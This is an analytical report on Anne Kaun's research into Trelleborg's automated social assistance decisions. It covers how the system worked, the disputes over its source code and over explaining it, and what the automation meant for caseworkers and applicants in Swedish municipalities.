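# Anne Kaun's research on Trelleborg's automated social assistance decisions

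## How Trelleborg's system worked and why the municipality introduced it

Trelleborg is an industrial town of about 45,000 people at the southern tip of Sweden. In 2017 its municipality became the first in the country to automate some decisions on applications for social assistance, the means-tested support that Swedish municipalities pay to people who cannot otherwise cover rent and food. Anne Kaun, professor of media and communication studies at Södertörn University in Stockholm, has studied the disputes that followed. She published her main article on the case in 2021 and returned to it in *The Data Welfare State* (2025), a book with Anu Masso.

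Kaun's interest in welfare offices grew out of social media, where people know that algorithms steer what they see and many distrust the platforms for it. She wanted to find out what happens when public authorities adopt similar tools, according to *Automated decision-making challenges trust in authorities*, an undated profile by the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation, which funds her research. Swedish national agencies had long automated routine decisions on parental allowances, income tax and provisional driving licences, as the foundation's *Anne Kaun* points out. She was struck that in cases like Trelleborg, software had reached "the very heart of the welfare system". She now also directs Södertörn's Hub for Digital Welfare Research, according to *Anne Kaun*, her author page at the Brussels think tank FEPS.

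### Social assistance and robotic process automation

Under the Social Services Act of 2001, social assistance (*ekonomiskt bistånd*) consists of one part that follows a national norm and another that covers additional reasonable personal expenses. Recipients must reapply every month and do what they can to support themselves, which for most means looking for work. Each decision therefore requires a calculation of income against permitted expenses, as well as a judgement about whether the applicant is trying hard enough to find a job and whether any extra expenses are reasonable. Trelleborg's software automated much of the calculation but far less of the judgement.

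Trelleborg automated social assistance decisions with robotic process automation (RPA), software that follows fixed rules to carry out the steps a clerk would take across existing computer systems. It does not learn from past cases. *Translating Robotic Process Automation in Social Work* (Ranerup, 2020) calls RPA "AI-Lite" because it cannot develop its own algorithms. A manager told Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen (2022, *Digital Discretion*) that Trelleborg built its version by filming a caseworker at the keyboard and programming the same steps into the software. Agneta Ranerup, of the University of Gothenburg, and Helle Zinner Henriksen, of Copenhagen Business School, interviewed the municipality's politicians, managers and caseworkers between 2017 and 2019, and much of the detailed knowledge of the system comes from their research.

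The "Trelleborg model" is a whole reform of social assistance, though people often use the name to mean just the software. The municipality moved social assistance to its labour market agency, put the application form online and pressed applicants to start looking for work immediately. It introduced robotic process automation (RPA) after these changes.

### The reform from 2010 to 2017

The municipality decided in 2010 to set up a separate labour market administration, which took over social assistance from social services. Höglund Rydén (2019), in *Trelleborgsmodellen*, a master's thesis in public administration, reconstructs how this came about from nine interviews and a large collection of municipal records. Politicians took the formal decision, but the idea came from officials, who pushed for it. No written policy laid out the model in advance. The municipality adopted a digital strategy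 and set up a council responsible for the issue, but her interviewees said that the strategy came after the work had begun and that the council was inactive. One of them thought the work moved so fast because there was no clear policy.

Staff objected to the reorganisation, and some wrote to the political board to oppose it. Höglund Rydén's interviewees recalled that resistance eased only after the municipality had moved power away from the traditional group of social workers. Ola Johnsson, who launched the online form, gave a similar account in Computer Weekly's *Swedish authorities introduce robots to help social workers*. He said the social workers were angry and nearly threw out the proposal, but later changed their minds. By then Johnsson worked for the consultancy PwC, helping other municipalities do the same thing, so he had reason to present the outcome favourably. Conservatives ran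 the town from 2010 to 2014, and the Social Democrats who replaced them continued the reform.

In 2014 the municipality opened a help desk in the town hall. On 1 September 2015 it launched the online application, and within three months up to 60% of applications came in online, according to Johnsson. In 2016 it tried automation on simpler matters, such as applications for security alarms in elder care. It began using RPA for social assistance in the spring of 2017.

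The big gain in speed came from reorganisation, less paperwork and, towards the end, an online form, at least a year before any software decided a case. According to the municipal report that Ranerup cites, most applicants had a decision within one working day by 2014, compared with eight working days before. For 2015 the municipality put the share at 97%. A description that the municipality supplied for the OECD's *New ways of providing social support through process automation* gives the old waiting time as ten days, which makes the gain look larger.

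### One application, from form to payment

New applicants log in with an electronic ID or fill in a paper form. They list the members of their household, its income, and expenses such as rent, broadband, medicine and childcare. The instructions are in Swedish, English and Arabic, but applicants must answer in Swedish. Help desk staff assist people who get stuck. The platform then offers a choice of appointment times for the following day.

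At that meeting, a caseworker who specialises in the labour market checks whether the applicant has registered as unemployed, has applied for jobs and has a CV. The two agree on a plan of activities. Someone who cannot work has to bring a certificate, and a different caseworker takes over, so a person handles the first application in either case.

The software is most useful a month later, when the applicant renews. According to Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen, the program logs in to the municipality's case management system under the role of a caseworker and copies the details from the form into a spreadsheet for checking. It also looks for a working activity plan. *Central authorities slow to react as Sweden's cities embrace automation of welfare*, a 2020 report by AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that monitors automated decisions, describes how the software compares the new income and expenses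 with last month's. It also fetches tax and income statements and student loan data from a database that pools records from seven agencies. If little has changed, the software makes the decision and the money goes out. If the applicant's situation has changed significantly, it passes the case to a caseworker. For example, an application might need a caseworker if it includes overdue rent from an earlier month on top of the current rent. The applicant gets a text message and an email when a decision is ready.

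In 2017 caseworkers handled all rejections by hand. A manager said in October 2018 that approvals are much easier to program, because a refusal can have many grounds and the municipality must justify it. By August 2019 leading officials told Ranerup that RPA now supported refusals too. This could mean that it issued them or only that it prepared them. Applicants could appeal throughout, on paper at first and online from July 2019.

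Eleonore Schlyter of Trelleborg municipality told AlgorithmWatch that every applicant still gets an individual assessment, because a caseworker meets each new applicant and a human checks any new circumstances. This is a fair description of the first month. In later months, the human check depends on the software detecting new circumstances, and it can detect only changes that appear in the form or the agency records.

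### How much of it was automatic

Kaun describes the decisions as "fully automated" and says that a caseworker processes the first application, while the monthly follow-ups are processed automatically. The counts suggest that less was automated than she describes.

*Value positions viewed through the lens of automated decision-making*, Ranerup and Henriksen's first study of Trelleborg, from 2019, reports that in August 2017 RPA handled about 70% of applications with help from caseworkers and made the decision in 41% of those. By these figures, the software decided about 29% of all applications. Ranerup later read the same municipal report differently, writing that RPA alone decided 41% of all applications and helped with a further 30%. The later paper may have swapped the share RPA decided with the share it only helped with, since subtracting 29 from 70 leaves 41. The lower figure also fits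 better with later developments.

One of those later counts is a chart in the Trelleborg Department of Labour's undated slides, *Handling welfare support with RPA*. It shows the calculation of the benefit separately from the decision and payment for each month from January to August. The chart doesn't give a year, but it is probably from 2018, because RPA for social assistance had barely started in early 2017 and the latest full-year figures elsewhere in the slides are for 2017.

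| Source | Period | Cases counted | Software took part | Software decided alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranerup and Henriksen | August 2017 | Applications | about 70% | about 29% |
| Ranerup | 2017, same municipal report | Applications | about 71% | about 41% |
| Trelleborg Department of Labour | January–August, probably 2018 | Not stated | 63–79% (calculation) | 26–37% (decision and payment) |
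| Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen | Municipal reports of 2017 and 2019 | Digital applications | 85% | 30% |
| AlgorithmWatch | Early 2020 | Monthly renewals | Not stated | about one in three |

The figures in the rows are not directly comparable. If three-quarters of applications were digital, as in 2017, 30% of the digital ones is only 22 or 23 in every 100 overall. Most of the figures also come from the municipality, and AlgorithmWatch gives no source for its own. Still, in four of the five rows, the share that software decided alone is about a third or a little less. Kaun's wording is accurate if "processed" means that the software did some of the work, but not for most renewals if it means that no caseworker was involved. For people whose renewals went through without a caseworker, "fully automated" is a reasonable description of what happened that month. What to call the system as a whole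 became a matter of dispute.

It is unclear whether Trelleborg still uses the system in 2026. The Wallenberg profile, which cannot be older than Kaun's 2021 fellowship, says the town has used automated decisions "since 2017" and gives no end date. The latest detailed descriptions of the system date from 2019 and early 2020.

### What the municipality wanted from it

For their 2019 study, Ranerup and Henriksen interviewed two leading politicians, four managers and two caseworkers in the autumn of 2017, and read 14 municipal documents and presentations. They sorted their findings into four groups of public values: professionalism (legality, equal treatment and accountability), efficiency (value for money), service (quality and attention to the citizen) and engagement (democratic participation). In Trelleborg, engagement consisted mostly of promoting the model to other towns.

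Interviewees mentioned professionalism most often (69 times, against 57 for efficiency, 41 for service and 17 for engagement). In the documents, efficiency came up slightly more often than professionalism (57 times to 54). These counts don't measure how much each value mattered when the municipality chose RPA. Six of the eight interviewees had driven or implemented the change, and all eight worked for or governed the municipality. The researchers warn that such "insiders" may tend towards a positive view, and they interviewed no applicants. The study is therefore good evidence of how the municipality justified itself, but only weak evidence that the justifications were true.

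Speed was the most visible aim, but RPA could improve it only a little because most people already had an answer within a day. Schlyter told AlgorithmWatch that decisions which might have taken two days now took less than a minute. That difference matters somewhat to someone waiting for rent money, but it is much smaller than the fall from eight days.

Another main reason Schlyter gave was to free staff from handling documents so that they could meet applicants. The text for the OECD gives the same reason and adds that "technology was not the focus of change". A manager told Ranerup that the support mattered more than the RPA. The argument depends on how the municipality uses the hours saved, because it can also use them to reduce staff. Trelleborg did cut the number of caseworkers who process applications.

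The municipality expected to save money in two ways. Automation would make administration cheaper, and people who found work would stop drawing assistance. The second saving seems to have mattered more to the politicians. One of them described the thinking to Ranerup as "85/15", meaning that 85% of applicants are simply unemployed and 15% have more serious problems, so a municipality that wants to cut its costs must help people into jobs. The labour market agency planned to spend another 600,000 kronor on the software in 2018, and hoped to bring in other municipalities' cases to make the project large enough to be workable.

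The 85/15 rule reflected a view of what social assistance is for. Slides from the Trelleborg Department of Labour contrast a "social perspective", focused on the right to support and "deep personality mapping", with a "labour market perspective" of self-sufficiency and "workplace first". This contrast is a sales pitch that makes the choice look easier than it is. A person in the 15% may need the slow inquiry that the slides present as the old way. There was some unease even among insiders. One politician admitted that perhaps not everyone wants the plan for getting into work, "but they get it anyway". Ranerup and Henriksen classify this as "unwanted services".

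The most interesting reason is trust. Applicants used to send in bank statements and other proof with every application, and the municipality stopped asking for most of it. It argued in a 2015 report that Swedish agencies had built their controls on the assumption that most people cheat, and said Trelleborg would organise its work around the honest majority. One of Höglund Rydén's interviewees had hosted more than 90 study visits from other authorities. At nearly every one, the visitors asked how Trelleborg knew it was not overpaying people, but nobody ever asked how it knew that people received everything they were entitled to.

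Trusting applicants without asking for documents also made automation easier, because a program can copy fields from an online form much more easily than it can read an attached rent bill. The municipality still made some checks. The software looked up income in the agency database, and caseworkers normally asked every tenth applicant for documents, though in February 2017 they asked all of them. A manager who described these checks did not know how many applicants were aware that robots made decisions. Ranerup and Henriksen count this as a conflict between values, since the municipality asked citizens to accept a process that it did not fully show them. From May 2019, new applicants again had to attach documents, including a rental contract and a bank statement.

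## Kaun's analysis of the disputes over the source code and the meaning of automation

Trelleborg's officials explained their system to dozens of visiting authorities but had more trouble explaining it to critics. In June 2018 Simon Vinge, chief economist of a union that represents social workers, asked the municipality how the software reached its decisions. In the autumn of 2019 Fredrik Ramel, a journalist at Swedish public radio, asked for the source code, the written rules that the software follows. Neither was satisfied with the response, so Vinge complained to the Parliamentary Ombudsman (JO) and Ramel went to court.

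In *Suing the algorithm*, Kaun (2021) compares the two disputes. She asks how the people involved defined automated decision-making, and what each definition means for caseworkers and applicants. She finds that the municipality, the union, the journalists and the court described the same software in partly conflicting ways. In her view, these descriptions affect who is accountable for a decision and what the public is allowed to see.

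Kaun interviewed the project leader for automation and a civil servant in Trelleborg, both on 17 October 2018, and later drew on an interview with Vinge. She also read the court's decision, Vinge's correspondence with the Ombudsman and the municipality, opinion pieces and press reports. She lists no interview with Ramel, so his side comes from his written request and the ruling. The two municipal interviews took place four months after Vinge's first request and about a year before Ramel's. Staff were describing the software before either dispute had reached an authority, so the interviews can't show whether the disputes changed anyone's mind.

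### Imaginaries and mundanization

Kaun starts from the idea of a sociotechnical imaginary. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology, defines imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people hope to reach through science and technology. Institutions adopt such a vision, repeat it in public and build things to match it, often beginning with a pilot project. Trelleborg expressed a vision of this kind in 2019 with an image in its email signatures, promising that robots would take care of the processing while the municipality took care of the citizens. The slogan describes a welfare office that people might want, but it doesn't specify whether the robot makes decisions.

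Kaun finds imaginaries useful for studying the futures people want, but less useful for studying struggles over what a technology is and does. She therefore borrows a second concept, "mundanization", from the Swedish ethnologist Robert Willim. Willim drew on domestication theory, which media researchers developed to explain how people fit new media into everyday life. He argued that people can use a complex technology routinely only if they ignore much of it. Most people who pay by card don't know how banks settle the payment, and shopping would be very slow if they had to. A definition can also lead people to ignore parts of a technology. Calling Trelleborg's software "decision support" draws attention to the caseworker and away from the renewals that no caseworker opened.

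Kaun's concepts of imaginaries and mundanization overlap. She introduces mundanization because imaginaries don't capture arguments about definitions, but she then treats imaginaries as one form of mundanization. In her conclusion, she also uses the competing definitions as evidence of how people produce imaginaries together. Her analysis would be clearer if it separated the municipality's promise about the future from its description of the software.

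There is also some tension between mundanization and lawsuits, because Willim's concept is largely about forgetting a technology and lawsuits make people look closely at it. Kaun answers that the disputes show people negotiating the meaning of the technology before it disappears from view. Kaun's (2020) slides for a conference of journalists, *Tracking algorithms in the social welfare system*, similarly describe an "ongoing negotiation process", though there she calls it "domesticating" the algorithm. Her answer is reasonable, but it means the disputes may have delayed mundanization as much as they contributed to it.

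### Decision support or a robot called Ernst

The project leader told Kaun that Trelleborg did not fully automate its decisions on social assistance. She argued that the main question is whether an applicant is available for work. A civil servant judges this, and the judgement becomes part of the agency's final decision. An assigned civil servant is also formally accountable for each case, even if the software issues the decision. Under her definition, software can complete whole steps alone and still count as support.

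This benefits applicants because a named person remains responsible for errors. But it fits the first application much better than the monthly renewals. A caseworker who approved an activity plan in March has not judged whether the applicant looked for work in April, so the official may be accountable for a decision that he or she has never seen.

Other sources gave the software a larger role. Slides by the Trelleborg Department of Labour give separate figures for "decision and payment", which are hard to reconcile with the claim that the software only helps. *RPA in the Public Sector*, a marketing page by UiPath, whose platform Trelleborg used, credits the municipality with automating "critical welfare support decision processes". UiPath wanted to make its product sound important, whereas the project leader had some reason to play down the software's role, since she was speaking to a researcher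 soon after the union had started asking questions.

Staff had personified the algorithm at the start. The civil servant told Kaun that a working group had trouble relating to an algorithm, so its members drew one together on a large sheet of paper, each adding a part. "He kind of was born then," the civil servant recalled. The head of administration at the time named it Ernst.

By October 2018 staff had dropped the name "robot". The project leader said they had taught themselves to say "automated handling", and pointed out that no R2D2 was walking around the corridors. She admitted that "robot" was sometimes easier to understand. In 2020 the municipality still told applicants on its website that "the robot" did its tasks in the same way as a caseworker.

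It isn't clear how public the name Ernst was meant to be. The civil servant called it a working name that helped staff understand the project, but AlgorithmWatch reports that Trelleborg introduced Ernst as a "digital co-worker". Other municipalities did similar things. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020*, whose chapter on Sweden Kaun co-wrote, describes a "robot employee" called Yasmine in Nacka, near Stockholm.

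Ernst is the best example of mundanization in Kaun's article, because staff turned an unfamiliar set of rules into a character they could talk about. But the robot was also useful to the municipality's critics, because it is less odd to accuse a robot colleague of exceeding its powers than to accuse a spreadsheet. In January 2020 Vinge and Heike Erkers, the union's chair, argued in the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* that Trelleborg's rules on delegation did not cover the robot, so it was acting illegally.

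### The source code case

Ramel first raised the matter with the municipality and then went to the Danish company that had written the code. The company sent him back to Trelleborg, which owned the software. He then made a formal request under the principle of public access, a constitutional rule dating from 1766 under which documents held by Swedish authorities are open unless a law makes them secret. Trelleborg refused, saying the code was not an official document. When he appealed, it argued that the code was a trade secret.

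The administrative court of appeal in Gothenburg ruled in Ramel's favour on 21 February 2020. In the passage Kaun quotes, the court reasoned that the software met the municipality's specific needs and now belonged to the municipality, rather than being a licensed product still owned by a company with a commercial interest in it. The court also believed that releasing the code would not harm any individuals.

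Kaun reads the ruling as making the software a public record. That is true of Trelleborg's software, but the court's reasoning depends heavily on who owned it. A municipality that licensed a finished product could argue more strongly that the code was a trade secret, even if the product decided applications in exactly the same way. In *Myndigheters datorprogram*, a student law thesis at Lund University, Svensson (2017) had already written that software can be a public document under existing law and examined how this conflicts with copyright.

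After the ruling, journalists at the weekly *Dagens Samhälle* also requested the code. The municipality forwarded their request to the Danish company, and nobody checked the files for sensitive information before the journalists received them. The data journalism agency J++ analysed the code for the weekly and for AlgorithmWatch. J++'s *Algorithm investigations* (2020) lists the resulting articles and the agency's account, "Så granskade vi Trelleborgs biståndsrobot" ("How we examined Trelleborg's benefits robot"). Kaun used a blog post by J++ as background for her article.

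The code consisted of 136,000 lines of rules in 127 files. Some files seemed to contain rules that the municipality no longer used. The software also depended on other programs and data that the journalists did not have. According to AlgorithmWatch, a patient reader could begin to sketch a general decision tree but could not understand the rules with any certainty.

The files also contained the names and personal identity numbers of about 250 people. Kaun adds that they included information about elderly care at home, which suggests that the code covered more than social assistance. The personal data seems to have been in the code since 2017, and subcontractors could see it there. The municipality started an investigation and, according to a headline that J++ lists, reported the leak.

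The leak undermines the court's assumption that disclosure would harm nobody. But it is a weak argument against public access, because the law allows authorities to withhold secret details from otherwise public documents, and the municipality failed to check for them. The data should not have been in the code, and it might have stayed there unnoticed if Ramel had not appealed.

### The union's request for an explanation

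Vinge's union, Akademikerförbundet SSR, wanted "meaningful information" about how the software reached decisions, in a form that people without programming knowledge could understand. He did not ask for the code. He had several conversations and meetings with the municipality, which showed him a short film about the automation. He then asked for screenshots of the program that caseworkers used. He waited almost a year for a reply and then complained to the Ombudsman about the delay and the lack of meaningful information.

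Kaun writes at one point that Vinge complained in 2018. This cannot be right, because in her more detailed account he made his first request in June 2018 and then waited nearly a year after the meetings before complaining. AlgorithmWatch dates the complaint to September 2019, which fits this sequence.

After the complaint, the municipality sent Vinge some screenshots and a flow chart. Kaun reproduces one screenshot, which shows the decision tree in UiPath's program. Vinge told AlgorithmWatch that he still didn't know "which parameters lead to a declined application". Trelleborg replied that it had provided all the information people had asked for.

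Both statements could be true, because someone can get the screenshot they asked for and still not understand the decision. But the municipality could have answered part of Vinge's question in a few sentences by explaining the software's role in refusals, which had changed since 2017. Vinge would have learned more from this than from a picture of the decision tree.

When the source code became public, Vinge wrote that having it changed nothing. He also asked how authorities could explain machine learning if they struggled to explain a simple program with fixed rules.

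His legal case for an explanation was less straightforward than Ramel's case for the code. Kaun traces the phrase "meaningful information" to a 2018 Swedish government inquiry on digital administration, while AlgorithmWatch traces it to Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Article 15 gives rights to the person whose data an organisation processes, so a union can't simply claim them for itself. It also requires meaningful information about the logic of a decision mainly when the decision is based solely on automated processing.

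The municipality's definition of automation has some legal importance. Trelleborg could argue that it had no duty under Article 15 of the GDPR to explain the software's logic if the software only supported decisions, but affected applicants had a much better claim to an explanation if it made some decisions alone. Kaun mentions the GDPR's "right to explanation" only in her introduction, although it would have illustrated well why the definitions matter.

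It is unclear whether the Ombudsman decided the case. In early 2020, AlgorithmWatch expected a decision within months, but Vinge had heard nothing by that autumn. The complaint about delay was probably the stronger part, because the Ombudsman normally expects authorities to answer a request for a public document on the same day. But this standard applies to documents an authority already has, and someone may have to write an explanation for laypeople from scratch.

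A later case, unrelated to Trelleborg, shows how much this difference can matter. Someone asked the administrative court of appeal in Sundsvall to display two programs in compiled form, the form that a computer can run. According to *HFD 2024 not. 35* (2024), a notice from Sweden's Supreme Administrative Court (Högsta förvaltningsdomstolen), the Sundsvall court replied that it held no such document because it had only the readable source code and did not use the kind of tool needed to compile it. The Supreme Administrative Court rejected the person's appeal in June 2024. The case suggests that the principle of public access offers limited help to someone who has the code and wants to find out how it behaves.

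The union argued that people can't exercise their democratic rights if they don't know how authorities make automated decisions. It also had an interest in protecting its members' jobs. In its guidance to members, Akademikerförbundet SSR says that employers must negotiate before they introduce algorithms that perform central tasks, and uses social assistance as an example. The union has also published a handbook on such negotiations called *Din kollega har blivit en algoritm* ("Your colleague has become an algorithm"), according to *Simon Vinge*, a profile by the Icelandic union confederation BHM. Kaun gives this interest little attention when she discusses why the union defined automation as it did, although it doesn't make the request for an explanation less reasonable.

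### How well the evidence supports Kaun's argument

Kaun shows convincingly that people described the software in different ways. It is less clear that these descriptions all compete, because the same software can be source code, a public record and a form of decision support. Ramel may have asked for the code because Swedish law gives people a right to documents, so his request doesn't show that he saw automated decision-making as only code. The clearest conflict is over whether a person or the software decides routine renewals.

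Still, how each man framed his request affected what it produced. Asking for code led to thousands of pages of almost unreadable rules, while asking for an explanation led to a film and some screenshots. Neither gave an outsider a good account of why an application would succeed or fail, and Kaun is right that this depended partly on what people took "the algorithm" to be.

Kaun also calls the definitions "performative", meaning that they have effects, and says that the dominant one will affect caseworkers' discretion, residents' ability to appeal and the public's access to information. Her evidence supports only the claim about access to information. The court treated the software as the municipality's own document, and the code was released. She gives no example of a definition that changed what a caseworker could decide or whether an applicant could appeal.

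The article opens with British students' protests in August 2020 against an algorithm that had given almost 40% of them lower A-level results than their teachers expected. The government abandoned the algorithm and used the teachers' estimates. In Trelleborg, by contrast, the disputes produced documents and exposed a data leak, but Kaun reports no change in how the municipality decided applications.

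Kaun also takes a position in the dispute she analyses. Her abstract describes the cases as being about "fully automated decision-making", which the project leader denied. She had also criticised the trend publicly. AlgorithmWatch's *Sweden* quotes a newspaper article in which she and the media researcher Julia Velkova warned that citizens do not know whether an algorithm or an officer has made their decision. The concern is fair, and researchers are entitled to join public debate, but Kaun sometimes uses "fully automated" as a neutral description when its definition is contested.

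Her title suggests more litigation than the article describes. She concedes in a note that the union's case was formally a report to the Ombudsman, who cannot impose penalties, so only Ramel's case went to court. She also interviewed only three people, two of whom worked for the municipality. They told her that little had changed for applicants, who often didn't realise that the municipality had automated part of the process. Kaun observes that citizens were hardly visible in the project and had no part in developing the software. She interviewed no applicants, so the article can't show how they would have defined the system or whether they wanted an explanation of it.

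## What automation changed for caseworkers and applicants

### From eleven caseworkers to three

The number of Trelleborg caseworkers handling social assistance applications fell from eleven to three. Kaun reports that this was one of the most discussed aspects of the automation.

The software can explain only part of the fall. It decided about a third of applications alone and did the calculations for many others, which must have saved a lot of work, but probably not enough to account for a fall of almost three-quarters. Earlier changes, such as the online form and the end of most document checks, also reduced the work of the caseworkers who process applications. Kaun doesn't date the two counts, so it's unclear how much of the fall came before the software started in the spring of 2017.

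According to Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen, many caseworkers could concentrate on labour market issues once they had fewer decisions to handle face to face. Schlyter, of Trelleborg municipality, told AlgorithmWatch that the municipality had relocated staff, so eight people did not necessarily lose their jobs. It is unclear whether the total number of employees fell.

The municipality involved caseworkers in building the system by filming and interviewing them and inviting them to workshops before the programming started. The project leader told Kaun that this was partly to give them a feeling of participation. The civil servant Kaun interviewed seems to have felt it, and was proud to take an active part and to be the first in Sweden to do so. But Kaun gives no example of caseworkers changing or stopping something that managers had planned.

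### Caseworkers' judgement

Caseworkers have discretion, meaning they can use their own judgement to decide a case within the law. Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen studied what happens to this discretion when software takes over part of the decision. They chose nine effects that earlier research had linked to technology, such as lower costs, more uniform decisions and clearer accountability. They looked for signs of each in their eleven interviews and in municipal reports.

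The research found mostly positive effects. Staff said they spent less time on easy cases and more on hard ones, such as appeals and cases that required reading expert opinions. One caseworker described the staff as neutral, because they could concentrate on the rules instead of applicants who might be "disappointed, angry, or threatening". Caseworkers also felt the software relieved them of some responsibility for decisions.

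These findings are about how caseworkers felt about their work. Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen didn't test whether the decisions were fair or uniform, and they note that the caseworker's role as a decision-maker had shrunk. The positive result therefore seems to mean that caseworkers were content to give up judgement in routine cases. Caseworkers who never meet angry applicants may have calmer days, but they may also not learn why the applicants are angry.

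Lupita Svensson, a social work researcher at Lund University, told AlgorithmWatch that the law on social assistance originally gave social workers wide discretion because it did not allow them to generalise. She argued that caseworkers can't keep making the same individual assessments when programmers convert that law into code.

Her objection depends on what counts as a correct decision. Trelleborg said in a 2017 report that the software's decisions were correct because they were based on the rules. In *Tekniken är den enkla biten* ("Technology is the easy part"), Svensson (2019) points out that two people with the same income and expenses can lawfully receive different decisions because their situations differ in other ways. A program that treats them identically may therefore decide one of the cases wrongly even if it follows its rules.

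But Svensson argues that caseworkers had lost much of this freedom before the software arrived. Over about 25 years, the rules had become so detailed that caseworkers were already doing a kind of "manual automation". The software may therefore have made an old restriction harder to escape, since a caseworker following a strict manual can still notice when it doesn't suit an applicant. Svensson's argument is plausible, but she did not compare decisions from before and after automation.

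She also doubts that a robot is impartial, because the municipalities told her they had modelled their software on social workers' procedures. The software can therefore copy whatever norms and values those procedures contain. This applies well to Trelleborg, where the filming that involved caseworkers in the project also supplied the program's steps. If the filmed routine was too strict about some expense, the software would be too strict about it every month.

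### What Svensson found in other municipalities

Akademikerförbundet SSR, the union that had asked Trelleborg to explain its software, decided at its 2018 congress to press for research on the effects of the Trelleborg model. This led to Svensson's report, which the union and Lund University paid for jointly. She surveyed all 290 Swedish municipalities and found 16 that used or were just starting to use a robot for social assistance. Only ten of them had used one for more than six months. She also drew on 26 interviews with politicians, managers and caseworkers in ten municipalities, but interviewed no applicants.

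Trelleborg was in the survey but probably not in the interviews. Svensson keeps the ten municipalities anonymous, and Trelleborg isn't among those she thanks for contributing.

Many caseworkers liked the online accounts where applicants could follow their cases, because fewer people rang to ask whether their papers had arrived or when the money would come. In some municipalities, caseworkers said they handled twice as many cases as before. But the job became more bureaucratic, with fewer meetings. Some enjoyed this, while others worried that they would overlook social problems behind the financial ones, for example in families at risk of eviction.

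The software also created work. It stopped when an applicant entered something it couldn't handle, and a caseworker had to finish the case. If an entry was wrong but looked valid, the software calculated the wrong amount, and staff would discover the error only in a spot check. Some caseworkers didn't trust the new process and kept asking for the old documents, which cancelled out much of the work the software saved.

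Managers had promised that the time saved would go to more skilled social work. Svensson found cases where they had instead left posts vacant, or where efforts to develop that work had stalled. The municipalities with the clearest goals had managed the freed time best. The union that helped pay for the study had an interest in showing that automation threatened its members' work, but the study also reported these successes.

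Svensson describes the robot as a small part of a much larger change, sometimes accompanied by a new view of what social assistance is for. Slides on her later research (Lund University, 2023) similarly state that RPA can't be separated from the rest of the digital infrastructure. This makes it hard to say what the software itself did, even for researchers who talk to the people using it. The slides also report that caseworkers felt more secure in their discretion and handled more cases, but had new administrative tasks.

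### The resignations in Kungsbacka

The strongest protest took place in Kungsbacka, about 300 kilometres north of Trelleborg. When the municipality introduced the Trelleborg model in 2018, 12 of its 16 social workers left. Some later returned, but most did not, according to AlgorithmWatch.

Inger Grahn, the union's local representative, gave two reasons, one of which was that the social workers thought automated decisions might be illegal. Grahn said she knew of no algorithm that could take individual cases into account well enough to follow the law, especially where children had special needs.

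The other reason was the reorganisation, which moved social assistance from the social services department to the department of work. Caseworkers feared that they would no longer see an applicant's whole situation, a problem that such a move could cause even without automation. A caseworker who first asks how quickly a parent can get a job can more easily miss that a child is doing badly.

Kungsbacka still hadn't introduced full automation in early 2020, so the social workers who left in 2018 had not seen a robot make decisions there. Their protest is good evidence that many of them found the reform as a whole unacceptable, but it can't show how automated decisions affect casework. AlgorithmWatch doesn't report how many left mainly because of the software and how many because of the reorganisation.

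Supervisors told Svensson that a kind of sifting had taken place over time, so that the staff who remained liked the new way of working. Some of Trelleborg's social workers had opposed the reorganisation years before Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen did their interviews. The least satisfied caseworkers may have resigned, so satisfaction among those who remain is weaker evidence than it first appears.

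### Applicants and the municipality's slogan

Kaun points out that Trelleborg's slogan about robots and citizens presents citizens as the beneficiaries of a system they had no part in developing. The staff she interviewed said the service was the same as before, except that decisions came faster.

Saying that applicants noticed no change is a strange defence of the reform. If caseworkers had more time for applicants, applicants should have noticed the extra help, even if they didn't notice the software. The staff may have meant only that the application process looked the same. Neither Kaun nor Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen interviewed applicants, who could have confirmed or corrected the staff's account.

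Staff at the town hall help desk would print out a refusal, explain the reasons and show the applicant how to appeal. They would not write the appeal, because they didn't want to be responsible if it failed. This is understandable, but an applicant who writes poor Swedish may need someone to write it for them.

Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen conclude that the reform supported democratic values from the municipality's perspective, "but not necessarily for the citizens". They were referring partly to the activity plans, which some applicants may experience as punishment. The plans would have raised this problem even without the software, but it made them harder to avoid because it checked for one at each renewal.

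### The 450 people who left assistance

Kaun reports that 450 people in Trelleborg stopped relying on social assistance in 2017, compared with about 168 five years earlier. She doesn't credit the software with the increase, and notes that the municipality and journalists also attributed it to a wider programme for getting long-term unemployed people back into work.

That is the more likely explanation, because the municipality made most of its other changes between the two counts, whereas the software handled social assistance for only part of 2017. A figure for 2016 would show how many people left assistance after most of these changes but before the software.

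The software also can't directly find anyone a job. It could have helped indirectly if caseworkers used the time it saved to coach applicants, but showing this would require measuring how much time it saved and how they used it. Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen suggest that lower spending may have come from more people supporting themselves as well as from cheaper administration, but say they didn't measure this.

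The two numbers are also hard to interpret without the total number of recipients. If more people received assistance in 2017 than five years earlier, more could leave even if each person's chance of leaving stayed the same. Jobs may also have been easier to find in 2017.

Kaun describes people leaving assistance for other ways of securing an income, which could include a job but also another benefit, so leaving isn't always a success. In general, the number of recipients can also fall because a municipality refuses more applications or people give up applying. Nothing in Kaun's article suggests that this happened in Trelleborg, but the count of 450 doesn't rule it out.

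### Stricter decisions after automation

*Automatisering av ekonomiskt bistånd* (Stranz, Germundsson and colleagues, 2024) examines decisions instead of staff accounts of them. The researchers collected 800 cases from four medium-sized Swedish municipalities, half from before the municipalities introduced RPA and half from after. Their summary doesn't name the municipalities, so it is unclear whether Trelleborg was among them.

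They found that assessments were far less generous after RPA was introduced, but found no significant relation between the use of RPA and the outcome of an application. Both results can be true if something else changed at the same time. For example, a municipality might have tightened its guidelines in the same year, or people might have applied for different things.

Generosity fell most noticeably in applications for expenses outside the national norm, which were also much more likely to be refused. These applications depend most on a caseworker's judgement, while RPA is best at the standard calculation, so it is less likely that the program simply refused people by itself. But caseworkers could still have become stricter because of the wider reform, for example if they had fewer meetings with applicants and knew less about why applicants needed the money.

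The study came from a larger Stockholm University project, *Outcomes of robot process automation support in practical work with social assistance*. The researchers originally planned to study five municipalities and to examine whether changes in approvals and payments differed by gender and ethnicity. They describe robot process automation (RPA) as software that proposes decisions, which social workers may then review. Trelleborg's software also issued some decisions on its own, so the study's results might not fully apply there.

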